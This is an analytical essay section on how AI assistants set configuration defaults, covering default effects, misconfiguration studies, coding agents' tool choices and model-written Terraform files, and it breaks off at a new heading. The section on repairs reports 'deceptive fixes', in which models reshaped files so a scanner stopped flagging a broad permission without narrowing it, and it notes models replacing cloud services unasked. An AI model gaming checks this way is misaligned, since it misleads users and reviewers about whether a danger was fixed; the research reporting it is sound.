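Whether an assistant's recommendation counts as a default depends on how it takes effect. Many recommendations are not defaults, because the vendor's preset stays in place until the user agrees to change it.

| Source of the value | If the user does nothing | What it takes to avoid the value |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's preset | The preset applies | Finding the setting and changing it |
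| Assistant's advice in a chat | The old value stays | Ignoring the advice |
| Assistant's proposal with an Apply button | The old value stays | Not clicking |
| File written by the assistant | The assistant's value applies once someone runs the file | Reading the file and editing the line |
| Agent that acts without asking | The assistant's value applies, unless an automated check stops it | Noticing the change and reversing it |

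An agent that acts without asking sets a default in the full sense, and so does an assistant that writes a long file nobody reads. The Apply button is harder to classify. A user who does nothing formally refuses the proposal, but people usually consult an assistant because something is wrong, and doing nothing leaves them with the problem. Clicking Apply is then much easier than working out another solution, so the proposal, like a preset, has the advantage of being the option that takes the least effort.

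Tailoring alone does not distinguish an assistant's proposals from defaults, because a default can also take a person's circumstances into account and still work by inertia. Goda and Manchester, in *Incorporating Employee Heterogeneity into Default Rules for Retirement Plan Selection*, studied a firm that preset one pension plan for younger employees and another for older ones. By comparing employees just on either side of the age limit, they found that presetting a plan raised enrolment in it by 60 percentage points.

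A more important difference is that an assistant can explain why it proposes a value and answer questions, while a preset usually comes without an explanation. The explanation could make people think, or it could just make the endorsement more convincing. Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale (2019) tested something similar in a randomised trial of software that helped older people choose a drug insurance plan. According to *Delegating Decision-Making to the Machine*, an account of the trial, an "expert" recommendation from the software increased switching by 8 percentage points, from a base of 28%. Personalised information without a recommendation had little effect on switching. People seem to have responded more to being told which plan was best for them than to the facts about the plans.

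The recommendation in the trial also overcame inertia by leading people to switch from the plan they had. The software increased the time they spent choosing, so they did not switch to save effort. The recommendation therefore differs from an ordinary default, which keeps people where they are and spares them the decision.

A game about hidden prizes allows a rough comparison of defaults and suggestions. Players choose among baskets and can pay to see what is in them. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) compares language models' choices in the game with those of human players from an earlier study. Among the human players, marking a basket as the default raised the share who took it from 51% to 88%. When the game instead suggested a basket at the start, only 37% took it. However, the default was always the basket with the most prizes in total, whereas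 the early suggestion was picked at random from six baskets. Players therefore had better reasons to turn the suggestion down, which makes the gap weaker evidence than it looks that suggestions have less effect than defaults.

How strongly an assistant's proposal acts as an endorsement probably depends on how much people trust AI advice. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) examines data from an earlier experiment that gave people identical advice under different labels. Participants revised their estimates about equally whether the advice was labeled as coming from a human or an AI. But laypeople could do the tasks themselves. Users faced with a storage rule they do not understand might rely on the assistant more, or be more wary of it.

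The assistant may also endorse a setting because the vendor preset it. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) sent 3,600 AI agents based on six models to a simulated grocery shop to choose one of two products in each of six categories. Without a preset, the agents chose the target product about half the time. When the shop had preselected it, they kept it 92% of the time, or 86% if the model reasoned at length first. When the product was labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction, they chose it even more often, 96% and 98% of the time respectively.

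Long reasoning helped some models much more than others. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 84% of the time without reasoning and 48% with it, which is no more than chance. Decision models, a new type of AI that picks from a list without generating any text and costs far less to run, were at the other extreme. *Nudging Decision Models* (Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues, 2026) found that three of these models kept the preselected product in 97.5% to 99.9% of choices in a similar shop.

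The agents' instructions didn't favour either brand of pasta, so keeping the preselected one did no harm. An agent that knows what a setting is for may well behave differently. But if an agent goes through a vendor's setup screens and leaves every box unchanged, the user may believe that it considered each one, and so trust a judgment it never made.

### Which findings apply to assistants

The research on defaults applies most directly to agents that act without asking. If the agent's chosen setting stays in place until the user changes it, the user has the same reasons to leave it alone as with any preset, including the mental effort of working out an alternative. That effort may be greater than usual, since many people use an assistant to avoid it.

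The research also applies after a user accepts an assistant's proposal, because the new setting is then the existing one and changing it takes another decision. The search-engine experiment is the closest parallel, because its participants agreed to a change somebody else had proposed, got help making it, and then heard nothing more. Suppose a user lets an assistant make a folder public for an afternoon so that a colleague can download something. Going by that experiment, a good share of such folders would still be public two months later. An assistant could avoid this by setting an expiry date when it makes the change.

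The measured effect sizes, a d of 0.68 and 27 percentage points, do not apply to an assistant's proposal with an Apply button. They come from comparing people who had to opt in with people who had to opt out, and a user shown such a proposal is in neither group. The effect also may not fade as it did with pensions, where people had a visible reason to reconsider and could catch up. At least until the user accepts a proposed change, the current setting is the reference point, which works against the change. An assistant that describes the current setting as the problem may remove that disadvantage, but nobody seems to have measured this.

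An experiment could settle much of this question. Researchers would take a setting with two equally suitable values and vary at random which one the vendor presets and which one the assistant proposes. They would also vary whether the proposal takes effect only when the user clicks to accept it or unless the user objects, and whether the assistant gives reasons. Checking the settings again after a few months would show how many users had changed their minds. The researchers could also tell some users that the assistant had picked between the two values at random. As with the lottery in Afghanistan, this would show how much of the effect remains when nobody can mistake the proposal for advice.

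## Misconfiguration: wrong by whose standard

An experiment with two equally suitable values leaves out the cases people worry about most, where one value is wrong. A setting can only be wrong by some standard, and people use at least three. They may judge a setting by whether it lets the system do its job, matches a baseline (a published list of vendor best practices), or keeps the people it affects safe.

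A misconfiguration is a setting that defeats the purpose of the system it belongs to or breaches that system's safety needs. Departing from a baseline does not by itself make a setting a misconfiguration, though it is often a good reason to look for one. *Investigating System Operators' Perspective on Security Misconfigurations* (Dietrich, Krombholz and colleagues, 2018) instead counts an operating error as a security misconfiguration if it lets an attacker affect a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. That definition covers the clinic's public bucket, but not a setting that only makes a server slow.

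### Where the standards disagree

A server's purpose and its baseline often conflict over ports, the numbered channels through which a computer accepts connections. Suppose a baseline says that servers should refuse outside connections on port 25, where email from other organisations arrives. This is good advice for a payroll server, since nobody sends it mail and an open port gives attackers a possible way in. Applied to the company's mail server, the same rule would stop incoming mail. A baseline can list exceptions, but somebody still has to know which servers need them. The number of settings makes this harder. *A Holistic Approach for Security Configuration* (Stöckle, 2024) counts more than 4,500 for an administrator of Windows 10, and includes broken functionality among the problems of securing them.

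A system can also do its job while harming strangers. Some internet servers answer a short request from anyone with a much longer reply. An attacker can send the server requests that carry a victim's return address, so the replies flood the victim. Dietrich and colleagues cite several reports of attackers using misconfigured servers in this way. The owner may notice nothing, because the server still works for its intended users.

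Safety is only sometimes part of the purpose. Keeping patients' pictures private is part of what a clinic is for, but the flooded victim has nothing to do with the server owner's business.

Baseline and safety are harder to separate, because most security baselines exist to protect people. But suppose a helpline for people with violent partners runs a website, and a baseline recommends logging every visitor's network address. The site works with or without the log. Anyone who obtained the log could use it to help identify people who had asked for help. But without it, the helpline might never learn that an intruder had been reading visitors' messages. Whoever wrote the baseline was thinking of intruders and probably not of violent partners, so the helpline has to weigh the two dangers. It might keep the log for a day and then delete it.

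When every value of a setting is wrong, the mistake is probably somewhere else. The clinic's public-access block was wrong whether on or off as long as the website used plain web addresses, so the mistake was in the kind of link.

### How often settings go wrong

*An Empirical Study on Configuration Errors in Commercial and Open Source Systems* (Yin, Ma and colleagues, 2011) examined 546 misconfigurations, 309 from a commercial storage system and the rest from four open-source programs. According to Xu and colleagues' 2015 paper on "knobs", Yin's team found that configuration problems made up 27% of all customer-support cases at a large US storage company and were the biggest contributor to its high-severity cases, at 31%.

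Xu's 2015 paper looks at what customers had set. The researchers obtained the settings of every customer who ran one version of a commercial storage system, many thousands of them. They also collected 168 complete configuration files for Apache and 260 for MySQL, which people had posted on forums and mailing lists, often because something had gone wrong. They counted a parameter as set if its value differed from the default. Separately, they read 620 problem reports about these three systems and Hadoop.

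| | Storage system | Apache | MySQL | Hadoop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters studied | 412 | 90 | 221 | – |
| Set by more than half of users | 6.1% | 16.7% | 10.0% | – |
| Set by fewer than 1% of users | 54.1% | 31.1% | 49.8% | – |
| Problem reports | 329 | 97 | 96 | 98 |
| Errors for which the report showed the settings | 207 | 40 | 45 | 40 |
| Share of those errors due to a wrongly kept default | 45.4% | 17.5% | 53.3% | 30.0% |

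Most customers therefore left most parameters alone. On its own this could mean that the defaults were good. The error reports show that some were not, at least for the people who kept them. In 137 of the 332 errors with enough detail to tell, or 41%, the user had not chosen a bad value but had kept a default that did not fit. (The researchers could not rule out that a few had kept it on purpose.)

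One Hadoop user lost data on a dozen machines because the program, by default, stored its files in a folder for temporary data, and the files were gone when the machines restarted. Nobody had changed the vendor's setting. That default might suit someone trying the program for an afternoon, but it defeats the purpose of a system meant to keep data.

The defaults that users wrongly kept were almost never for obscure parameters. In the storage system, only about 3% of these cases involved a parameter that fewer than 5% of customers had set, and in Apache and MySQL none did. An assistant that knew which settings other customers usually change could have asked about the right ones.

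Another large group of reports, ranging from 17% of the total for the storage system to 48% for Apache, came from people who could not work out how to get what they wanted. More than four-fifths of them were looking for the right parameter rather than the right value. Xu and colleagues searched Google for 90 such questions and found that the top five results would have helped with about a third of them when the users first asked. A search tool designed for settings did better, but could not connect "encrypt" with SSL, an encryption method. Language models make that sort of connection easily, so assistants probably help most with finding the right setting.

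These figures come from people who noticed a problem and reported it. A server crash leads to a support call, but a server that shows files to strangers usually doesn't, as St. Joseph Health found, so support records are likely to miss many breaches of safety. The studies by Yin and Xu are also old, and because they share two authors, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

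### Whether designers cause the errors

In *Do Not Blame Users for Misconfigurations*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2013) argue that software designers are responsible for much of the problem. They point out that a value is an "error" only because it doesn't match what the developers require, and that the requirement may be unreasonable. Developers write programs that tolerate disk and network failures, but often assume that users will never mistype anything.

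In one example, a storage product accepted a certain name only in lower-case letters. When a customer typed part of it in capitals, the storage could not be found. Two documents explained the rule, but finding the cause took 75 rounds of messages with the customer. In another example, the directory server OpenLDAP crashed if an administrator asked for more than 16 listener threads. The limit was not in the manual, and the crash message did not mention threads. When the researchers reported this, a developer declined to change either the program or the manual because the setting was invalid.

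To see how common such behaviour was, the researchers built a tool that reads a program's source code and works out which values each setting accepts. It then tries values that break those rules and records what happens. In seven programs, it found 743 bad reactions, of which developers had confirmed or fixed 364 by the time of publication. In 599 of the 743, the program changed or ignored the user's value without notifying the user. Squid, a program that keeps copies of web pages, treated any value other than "on" as off, so a user who wrote "yes" or "enable" could reasonably have thought the feature was running when it wasn't.

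Some developers did not accept the argument, answering that the manual covered the point or that anyone who adjusts such values reads the code. One wrote that people who do not work carefully "should not maintain the server at all". These replies are easy to dismiss, since the MySQL manual alone ran to 4,502 pages.

A better reply is that flexible software needs informed operators. The same database software may store a hobbyist's record collection or a bank's accounts, and its designers cannot know how much memory each machine has or who should be able to connect. If they fix these settings themselves, the software will suit fewer people. Xu and colleagues concede that there is a tradeoff between usability and flexibility, and that software cannot set every parameter automatically.

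Their figures support both sides. They reviewed past misconfigurations of four systems that Yin's team had collected, and estimated that better design and error messages could have prevented 24% to 38% of them, depending on the system. In another 18% to 38%, the setting was valid but did not do what the user intended. For example, a permission can be valid but too narrow for the user to open their own files. Better error messages would not help there, because the program has no error to report.

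The need for informed operators also justifies a long list of settings less well than a short one. In their 2015 paper, Xu and colleagues calculated that the storage company could hide or remove 51.9% of its parameters and affect fewer than 1% of customers. Informed operators are also becoming less typical. *An HCI View of Configuration Problems* (2016) observes that many people who now administer systems are not full professionals. Assistants will presumably bring in more of them, since the clinic's owner would never have edited a bucket policy by hand.

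So designers cause many of the errors in which a value breaks a rule, and could prevent them without knowing anything about the user. For the errors of intention, somebody has to know what the system is for. (Who should take the blame is a separate matter.)

### What operators say went wrong

Dietrich and colleagues interviewed six system operators by online chat and then surveyed 221 in the summer of 2017. At first, 77% said they had misconfigured something that affected security. The figure rose to 89% when the researchers showed them a list of specific mistakes, such as faulty firewall rules and missing updates. Only 31% said that one of their own mistakes had led to a security incident, which fits the suspicion that most safety breaches never reach a support desk.

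The operators also marked which causes they had encountered. Lack of knowledge was the most common (79%), followed by one person having sole responsibility (77%) and lack of experience (76%). Among causes related to the software itself, the use of defaults ranked first. These percentages measure how many operators had encountered each cause at least once, not how many errors it produced, and a cause that is easy to recognise may score higher than one that does more damage. The respondents were volunteers, and nearly half worked in Germany.

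The interviews give a better idea of how the causes combine. A network engineer at a large public healthcare provider had misconfigured a firewall and exposed many internal hospital systems. The engineer had recently left school, had little training, and had a manager who expected staff to figure things out themselves. Another operator said that with a new system, getting it to work usually matters more than learning which settings make it secure. A third mentioned online tutorials that recommend giving everyone full rights to a folder, advice that language models may repeat.

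Under time pressure, operators naturally work to the standard they can check at once, which is whether the system does its job. The clinic's owner did the same.

An assistant might help with two of the most common causes of misconfiguration. It can supply knowledge of the product and gives someone who works alone a second opinion, but it has much less information about the hospital.

### What a checker can tell

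Many organisations run automatic checkers over their settings. The simplest compare each value with the program's rules, such as the range of numbers it accepts. Yin and colleagues found that between 38.1% and 53.7% of mistakes in setting parameters broke such a rule or a required format, so a checker could in principle catch them. The remaining 46% to 62% were legal but wrong values.

Valid settings can cause problems that are hard to foresee. *Automated Reasoning and Detection of Specious Configuration* (Hu, Huang and Huang, 2020) studies valid settings that make a system unexpectedly slow. It describes one that passed a trial on part of a system, then caused an outage when the operators applied it everywhere. *Rethinking Software Misconfigurations in the Real World* (2024) sorts the causes of 823 cases into broken rules, missing resources, clashes between components, and misunderstandings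 of what a setting does. A checker that reads only the configuration file cannot detect a full disk or a user's misunderstanding of a setting.

*Challenges in Validating FLOSS Configuration* reports that programs often do not contain the information needed to check their settings. The study covered 2,683 places where 16 open-source programs read their settings. Some of the information is in a different system. In Yin's cases, 22% to 57% of misconfigurations involved settings outside the program under study, some of them on other machines.

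Security scanners also have the opposite weakness of flagging settings that are right. A scanner typically compares a cloud account with a baseline and lists every departure. In *JAF*, a paper from the security company Averlon, Garg, Cheezum and colleagues (2026) tried to sort such findings with a language model. They took 315 assets, such as virtual machines and containers, each with 1 to 54 findings. For each asset, the model had to identify which software needed which flagged settings.

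Whether a setting is wrong depends on what the machine does. Distributed storage software may need broad access to disks and devices on a worker node, where it handles the data. A bastion host, the machine that administrators log in to first to reach the others, may run only a small storage management program that doesn't need this access. A scanner would print the same warning for both machines, but removing the access could stop the storage from working on the worker node, while leaving it in place on the bastion host needlessly gives an intruder more power.

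Along with the warning, Garg and colleagues told the model the asset's role, whether anyone could reach it from the internet, what important data the asset could reach, and which neighbouring firewalls or gateways affected it. The model drafted an answer, then reviewed and revised it over several rounds. In one version it reviewed each asset alone, and in the other it was also given its answers for eight other assets. The second version's answers passed a later check more often and more consistently.

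But the same model wrote the answers, reviewed them and did the later check, and in that check it again compared each asset with others. No human experts graded the results. The experiment therefore shows that comparison makes the model's answers agree better with each other and with its own later judgment, but not how many were correct. Comparison could even hide a mistake, because a careless permission that a company's engineers had copied onto every machine would look normal.

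Even a correct answer would settle only whether the software needs the setting. The storage program may need broad access on a machine that is too exposed to allow it safely. In that case the warning was useful, and the company should move the machine behind a firewall or choose different software.

### What an assistant has to know

If a program cannot accept a value, an assistant can call it an error without asking anyone. For example, 32 listener threads is the wrong setting for a version of OpenLDAP that crashes above 16, whatever the server is for. The assistant only needs to know the version and its actual limits, which may not be in the manual.

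To judge whether a setting the software accepts is wrong, an assistant needs to know what the system is for, whom it affects and what surrounds it. An assistant with access to the system can check some of this. If port 25 is open, it can see whether a mail program is running and whether any mail has arrived lately. But this evidence can mislead. The traffic might come from an intruder, and a port that has had no traffic for months might be the one a backup system uses once a year.

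Knowing whether somebody chose the value also helps. A team that keeps its infrastructure as code may leave a comment explaining that a port is open for a supplier who connects on Fridays. The reason may be bad or outdated, but the assistant can ask about the supplier before closing the port. A default rarely comes with such a comment, so the assistant can't tell whether the owner considered the setting or never knew it was there.

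A configuration rarely specifies who should be able to see a file or who might be harmed through a log. An assistant that does not know this can accurately report that a value departs from a particular baseline and what that baseline is meant to prevent, but it would be guessing if it called the value a mistake. The clinic's assistant made the opposite guess when it treated a block that matched the provider's advice as the fault.

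## Recommendation: what assistants choose when the user does not specify

The clinic's owner never said who should see the photos, so the assistant had to decide, and it gave everyone access. Most requests leave similar choices open. Someone who asks for a database seldom mentions backups, encryption or which machines may connect to it, but a running database needs a setting for each.

### Where a recommendation comes from

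A language model learns from a large body of text, including public code, manuals and forum answers. Without other guidance, it tends to reproduce what is common there, which is not always good practice. *TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026) cites a survey by Vo and colleagues that found accounts with administrator rights by default in 84.5% of the Terraform repositories it covered.

The maker then trains the model further, for instance on people's ratings of its answers. This training can make the model quicker to act or more likely to ask the user first. Whoever deploys the assistant can add standing instructions, such as a rule to suggest only the company's own services.

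The user's project also affects what an assistant chooses. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) explains that many coding assistants read instruction files stored with the code, and that some keep notes from earlier sessions. A large project is too long for a model to read at once, so the software picks out the parts that look relevant. If it leaves out a comment saying that a supplier connects through a port on Fridays, the assistant will see that the port is open but not why.

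Assistants can also look things up. Ong's *Claude Code's Search Stack* examined a copy of Claude Code and found several routes to a recommendation: the model's memory, Anthropic's web search, a page fetched from a known address, and search tools or a browser that the user has connected. The route limits how current the advice can be. According to Anthropic, the reliable knowledge of Claude Opus 4.6, a current model in March 2026, extends to May 2025. AWS introduced organisation-wide enforcement of its public-access block in November 2025, so that model could recommend the feature only after looking it up. Even then, Claude Code often uses a second model call to summarise a fetched page, and the summary may omit a warning in the vendor's documentation.

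| Source | What it might contribute in the clinic's case | What the owner can see |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Forum answers that cure missing images by opening the bucket | Nothing |
| The maker's further training | A habit of fixing faults at once, or of asking first | At most, the maker's published principles |
| The deployer's instructions | A rule to ask before changing access | Usually nothing |
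| Vendor documentation | AWS's page on expiring links | The pages, if the assistant lists them |
| The existing project | Website code that uses plain web addresses | The files, though perhaps not which parts the assistant read |

The owner could ask the assistant why it proposed a public bucket and check whether the reasons it gives are good. But a model has no record of which texts made a proposal likely, so its answer is poor evidence of where the proposal came from. Researchers who want to know what an assistant chooses when the user does not specify usually run many such requests and count the results.

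### What coding agents pick

Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, studied which software tools Claude Code chooses when the user does not specify one. They wrote 100 questions in 20 categories, such as "i need a database, what should i use", and never named a product. For each of four small new projects, they asked three models the questions that applied, three times each. Of the 2,430 responses, 2,073 had a clear first choice.

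In some categories, Claude Code nearly always chose the same product. It picked GitHub Actions for automated building and testing 94% of the time, and Stripe for payments 91% of the time. For caching, which keeps copies of data close at hand, its most frequent choice accounted for only 42% of picks. The choice often depended on the project. For hosting websites, Claude Code chose Vercel for every JavaScript project and usually chose Vercel's rival Railway for the Python one. The big traditional cloud providers were never its first choice.

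Assistants' choices also depended on factors unrelated to the project. Rewording a question changed the leading tool in about a quarter of cases. Moving to a new model can also change the advice a user gets for the same project. Sonnet 4.5 usually connected a JavaScript program to its database with Prisma, a tool from 2019, while the newer Opus 4.6 always picked Drizzle, from 2022.

Claude Code asked a clarifying question instead of choosing a tool in 136 responses, under 6% of the total. It did this most often for tasks such as background jobs, where the right tool depends on how much work the system will have to do.

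Claude Code picked no product and wrote the feature itself in 12% of its clear choices. It did so every time someone asked for user logins in the Python project. Amplifying, the company that published the study, later repeated the questions with Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 and found that these newer models wrote their own code more often. A login system written this way has no outside vendor to set its defaults, publish advice on them or send out corrections, so the assistant that chose to build it also sets its defaults.

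Amplifying (2026) sells software vendors information on when coding agents choose their products, so it has an interest in showing that these choices matter. Ong and Vikati are careful to note that their counts do not show whether a tool that Claude Code picks 90% of the time is better than its rivals or just appears more often in the training data. They also used Claude Code to extract the choices from its own responses. The study measures choices of tools rather than settings, although each tool brings its own defaults, which people tend to keep.

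A second study, Amplifying's *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026), compared Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, with OpenAI's Codex. The two agents had the same favourite in 7 of 12 categories, and in six of those seven the favourite was to write the code themselves. Two of the larger differences involved products that the agents' makers own. Codex recommended Statsig, which OpenAI had bought, in 27% of responses about testing new features on some users first, while Claude Code never recommended it. Claude Code recommended Bun, Anthropic's tool for running JavaScript programs, in 63% of responses on that subject, compared with 13% for Codex.

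Amplifying calls the pattern correlational, and it may not mean that each agent favours its maker's products. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, but according to Ong, the training data for Opus 4.6 ends in August 2025. The model is therefore unlikely to have learned of the purchase from that data, although Anthropic's instructions to the agent could still have favoured Bun. A company may also buy a tool because its own products already depend on it. The agents differed almost as much over products that neither maker owns. For example, Codex chose Cloudflare's service for running small programs close to users 49% of the time, while Claude Code chose it 9% of the time.

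Users should perhaps worry more about changes they did not ask for, since someone who asks for a small correction has no reason to expect a new cloud provider. According to *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026), work by Zhang and colleagues (2025) on preferences among cloud providers found that models sometimes replaced the services in existing code when the user had not requested it.

### Model-written files and human ones

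Settings are harder to study than tools because someone has to decide which values are bad. Most researchers leave that to security scanners. Shaw (2026), in *Compared to What?*, points out that the number of problems a scanner finds in assistants' files means little without the same count for files people wrote, because the scanner might flag many problems in almost any file.

Shaw's benchmark, GenIaC-SecBench, has 100 deployment tasks, 60 simple and 40 complex. Shaw gave them to 12 model configurations, which covered nine models from six companies, some in more than one reasoning mode. The standing instructions asked for production-ready files and did not mention security. Three scanners then checked the 1,196 resulting files and 634 published templates written by people.

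The measure is density, the number of findings divided by the number of resources the file declares. If a file declares a bucket and an encryption key and the scanners report six findings, its density is 3. Small files tend to have higher densities. Among the human templates, the average was 4.51 for files with one resource and 1.10 for files with twenty or more. Shaw therefore compared model-written files only with human files of similar size, and every configuration's density was between 3.21 and 3.87 times the human density.

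The gap was widest in the smallest files, at 4.9 times for files with a single resource. It was 1.8 to 2.4 times for most larger files. For the largest, it was 1.4 times, which could be due to chance. Shaw observes that people are least likely to review a short file carefully, since five lines that define a bucket look obviously right.

But the single-resource figure may be too high. Shaw warns that resources were undercounted in two of the four file formats, at about one per file, which inflated their densities to 19 and 29 findings per resource. Many of those 240 files presumably ended up in the single-resource group and raised both its ratio and the overall one. Terraform files, where the count is most reliable, give a rougher but safer comparison. The models' files averaged 4.60 findings per resource and the human ones 2.75, even though the models' files were about ten times as large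 and large files usually score lower. So the models probably did worse than the templates, but how much worse is uncertain.

A bigger problem is that many of the prompts asked for something insecure, such as a server with an "open SSH port", which administrators use to log in remotely. If the model opens the port, the scanner reports a fault even though the model did what the user wanted. The first version of Shaw's paper wrongly said that the prompts specified only function. Lokesh Chauhan, who wrote *IaC-Guard-V* (2026), a test of model-written repairs, found the error while checking the published data. Both researchers then sorted the prompts, using different rules.

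| What the prompt asked for | Prompts, by Shaw's rules | Density relative to human files | Prompts, by Chauhan's rules | Density relative to human files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An insecure state | 52 | 3.72 times | 49 | 3.73 times |
| A protected state | 33 | 2.39 times | 41 | 3.38 times |
| Function only | 15 | 4.01 times | 10 | 2.50 times |

Only the last row covers what models choose when the user does not specify, and it is based on 10 or 15 prompts. The models did worst on those prompts under Shaw's rules but best under Chauhan's. Shaw therefore makes no claim about unprompted choices. The human templates are also an imperfect comparison, because the people who wrote them were working on other tasks and many wrote them as examples.

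Anthropic's extended thinking helped Claude Opus 4.6 a little on simple tasks, reducing findings per resource by 13%. An instruction to think step by step made no measurable difference. The model spent very little of its output on thinking, under 1% on complex tasks, so the test shows little about what longer reasoning could achieve.

### What changes when the user mentions security

*Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz, 2026) comes closer to measuring unprompted choices, because it varied how much security guidance the prompts included. It tested seven models on 17 tasks involving AWS storage, encryption keys and private networks. One version of each prompt only described the task. Another added general guidance, such as to encrypt data and block public access, and a third listed the exact rules that security scanners would apply. The table gives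 the share of files in which Trivy, one of the scanners, found no problem of medium severity or worse.

| Model | Task only | General guidance | Exact rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 3% | 76% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5% | 74% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1% | 36% | 16% |

Claude and Gemini could evidently write files that would pass, and mostly did so once the prompt mentioned security. GPT-5.4 did worse when given the exact rules because it attempted more elaborate designs, which produced more findings. Four smaller open models rarely wrote files that passed, regardless of the prompt.

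A failed check in the first column can be trivial. Checkov, the stricter scanner, passed none of these three models' files when the prompt gave only the task. The files most often broke rules requiring a bucket to send event notifications and to keep a copy of its contents in another region. The clinic's bucket could be safe without either. A scanner that reads only the file may also fail it for omitting the public-access block, which new buckets have on by default. So a failure means that the model did not write the protection into the file, though the vendor's default sometimes supplies it.

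Comparing the columns is more informative than reading the first column alone. A user who knows to ask for encryption and restricted access gets a much safer file than one who doesn't, and the second user needs the help more. Deployers could narrow that gap by putting general guidance in the standing instructions, where it would apply to every request. Neither Vargas and colleagues nor Shaw tested Fable 5 or later models, which may need less prompting.

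### Performance as the stated goal

Models can also beat a vendor's defaults when the prompt names a goal. In *Prompting for Performance*, Spieker, Matricon and colleagues (2025) asked five models to choose settings for x264, a program that compresses video. The goal was to maximize bitrate, the amount of data used for each second of video. Across 30 videos, every model's settings gave a significantly higher bitrate than the defaults, and in two extreme cases it was 270 and 840 times as high.

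This result doesn't show that the defaults were bad or that ordinary viewers would prefer the models' settings. Most people who compress a video want a lower bitrate, and a default has to balance file size against picture quality and speed. It's easy to beat a default on one of these if the others don't count. The options that models ranked highest control how strongly the program compresses, and setting those to zero produces an enormous file.

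It does show that the models could identify which options matter for a given purpose. That is useful, since finding the right parameter was a common difficulty in the support cases Xu and colleagues studied. The models were much worse at fine comparisons. When Spieker and colleagues gave them two complete configurations for one of eight programs and asked which would perform better, their answers were about as accurate as random guesses.

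Adding x264's own help text to the prompt made no significant difference. Spieker and colleagues suggest that the models may already have learned its contents, or that the best settings depend on the machine and the video, which no manual can cover. They did not let the models run anything, whereas an agent with that ability can compress a short clip with each configuration and compare the results instead of guessing.

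### Repairs that satisfy only the checker

When a scanner flags a file, the user may paste in the warning and ask the assistant to fix it. The stated goal is then to clear the warning, which is not quite the same as removing the danger. Alsaid and colleagues gave three older models a Terraform file with one Checkov warning and asked for a minimal repair. Their main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, cleared the warning in 80 of 96 cases.

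Human reviewers then examined the repairs for which Terraform could determine what would change in the cloud. In the 23 files where the researchers had planted a fault, no model's repair silenced the checker without fixing the fault. The reviewers judged that repairs did this in 8 to 10 of the 14 files from real projects, depending on the model. Alsaid and colleagues call such repairs deceptive fixes, a term that refers to the result and not to intent.

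Their typical example is a permission with an asterisk in place of a resource name, so it applies to every resource. The checker looks for the asterisk in one part of the file. After the model rearranges the file, the checker no longer finds the asterisk, but the permission is just as broad.

However, nine of the main model's ten cases concern a single Checkov rule, CKV2_AWS_11, which Alsaid and colleagues describe as a rule against such asterisks but Vargas and colleagues list as one that requires logs of network traffic. If Vargas and colleagues are right, the repairs may have added the logs as requested, and the broad permissions would be a separate fault. The number of cases is also uncertain. When the researchers supplied missing parts so that Terraform could process more of the real files, they examined 31 repairs and found no deceptive fixes.

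An earlier study by Low and colleagues, which Alsaid and colleagues cite, gives some independent support. GPT-4 removed about 85% of Checkov's warnings, but a fifth of the apparent successes either produced an invalid file or did not address the actual fault. The rate probably depends on the kind of fault. Missing encryption, which is easy to repair, is the largest group in the collection of faulty Terraform files that *IaC-Guard-V* draws on. The paper's test set deliberately includes a larger share of public-exposure faults so that easy repairs do not inflate the models' scores.

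### Familiar remedies

Malacaria and Zhang (2026), in *Structured but Fragile*, tested whether models can choose security measures that address a particular system's weak point, which generally sound advice can miss. Each of their seven attack scenarios included a map of the steps an intruder could take and a list of controls, which are protective measures that hinder particular steps. Four models chose controls within a budget, and the researchers compared these choices with the best possible ones, which they calculated mathematically. On the smaller maps, the models' choices were close to the best.

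The models also graded one another's plans. In a scenario about stolen payment cards, they gave the highest marks to a plan built around point-to-point encryption, which protects card data from the shop's terminal onwards. Such encryption is a well-known measure against this kind of theft, but the plan covered the routes on the map less well than the best plan did. The preference appeared in one scenario out of seven and disappeared when the models graded in words instead of numbers. It may not have been a mistake, because the "best" plan is best only if the map and its assumed figures are right, and general experience could be a better guide.

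Another test supports the first results. Malacaria and Zhang replaced the controls' names with numbers but left the map in the prompt, and the grades hardly changed, so the models were not relying mainly on familiar names. When the researchers also removed the map, the models gave top grades to a plan that bought the controls with the highest individual ratings. That was a reasonable way to judge without other information, but it ignored where an intruder would go.

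Labels had a stronger effect than familiarity. A deliberately poor plan scored 1.76 out of 6 when it was anonymous and 3.44 when the researchers called it optimal. An assistant that reads web pages will often find settings labeled "best practice", and the label might lead it to rate them too highly.

The clinic's assistant had not worked out who might want the photos or how they could reach them. Encrypting the stored files would not keep strangers from seeing the patients if the storage service decrypts files for anyone allowed to read them, because the public rule allows everyone. An assistant could easily have proposed encryption along with that rule anyway, since it is standard advice.

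## Approval and understanding: what a user's yes shows

If the assistant had proposed encryption along with the public rule, the clinic's owner would probably have said yes to both. Approval means that the user accepts a proposed setting or action, and here it took one click. The click lets the assistant go ahead, but we can't tell from it why the owner agreed, and the reason may have little to do with the setting.

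### Four reasons for a yes

A user who approves a change may know what it does and agree with it. They may not know, but trust the assistant or the company behind it. They may mostly want to get back to work, or they may have accepted so many requests that they click without deciding anything. One way to tell these cases apart is to ask what would have led the user to say no.

| Reason for the yes | What might have turned it into a no |
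|---|---|
| Informed agreement | Learning that the setting has a different effect |
| Trust in the source | The same proposal from a stranger, or news of the assistant's mistakes |
| Wish to get on with the task | A way to finish just as quickly without the change |
| Habit | A request that looked unlike the usual ones |

Most approvals probably mix these reasons. The clinic's owner wanted the gallery to work and presumably trusted the assistant enough not to ask questions. A log would record the same click in every case, but what the owner's colleague could conclude from it would depend on the reason. Informed agreement would be some evidence that the setting is right, while approval out of habit would be none. Approval out of trust would be only as reliable as the assistant's track record.

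### A test for understanding

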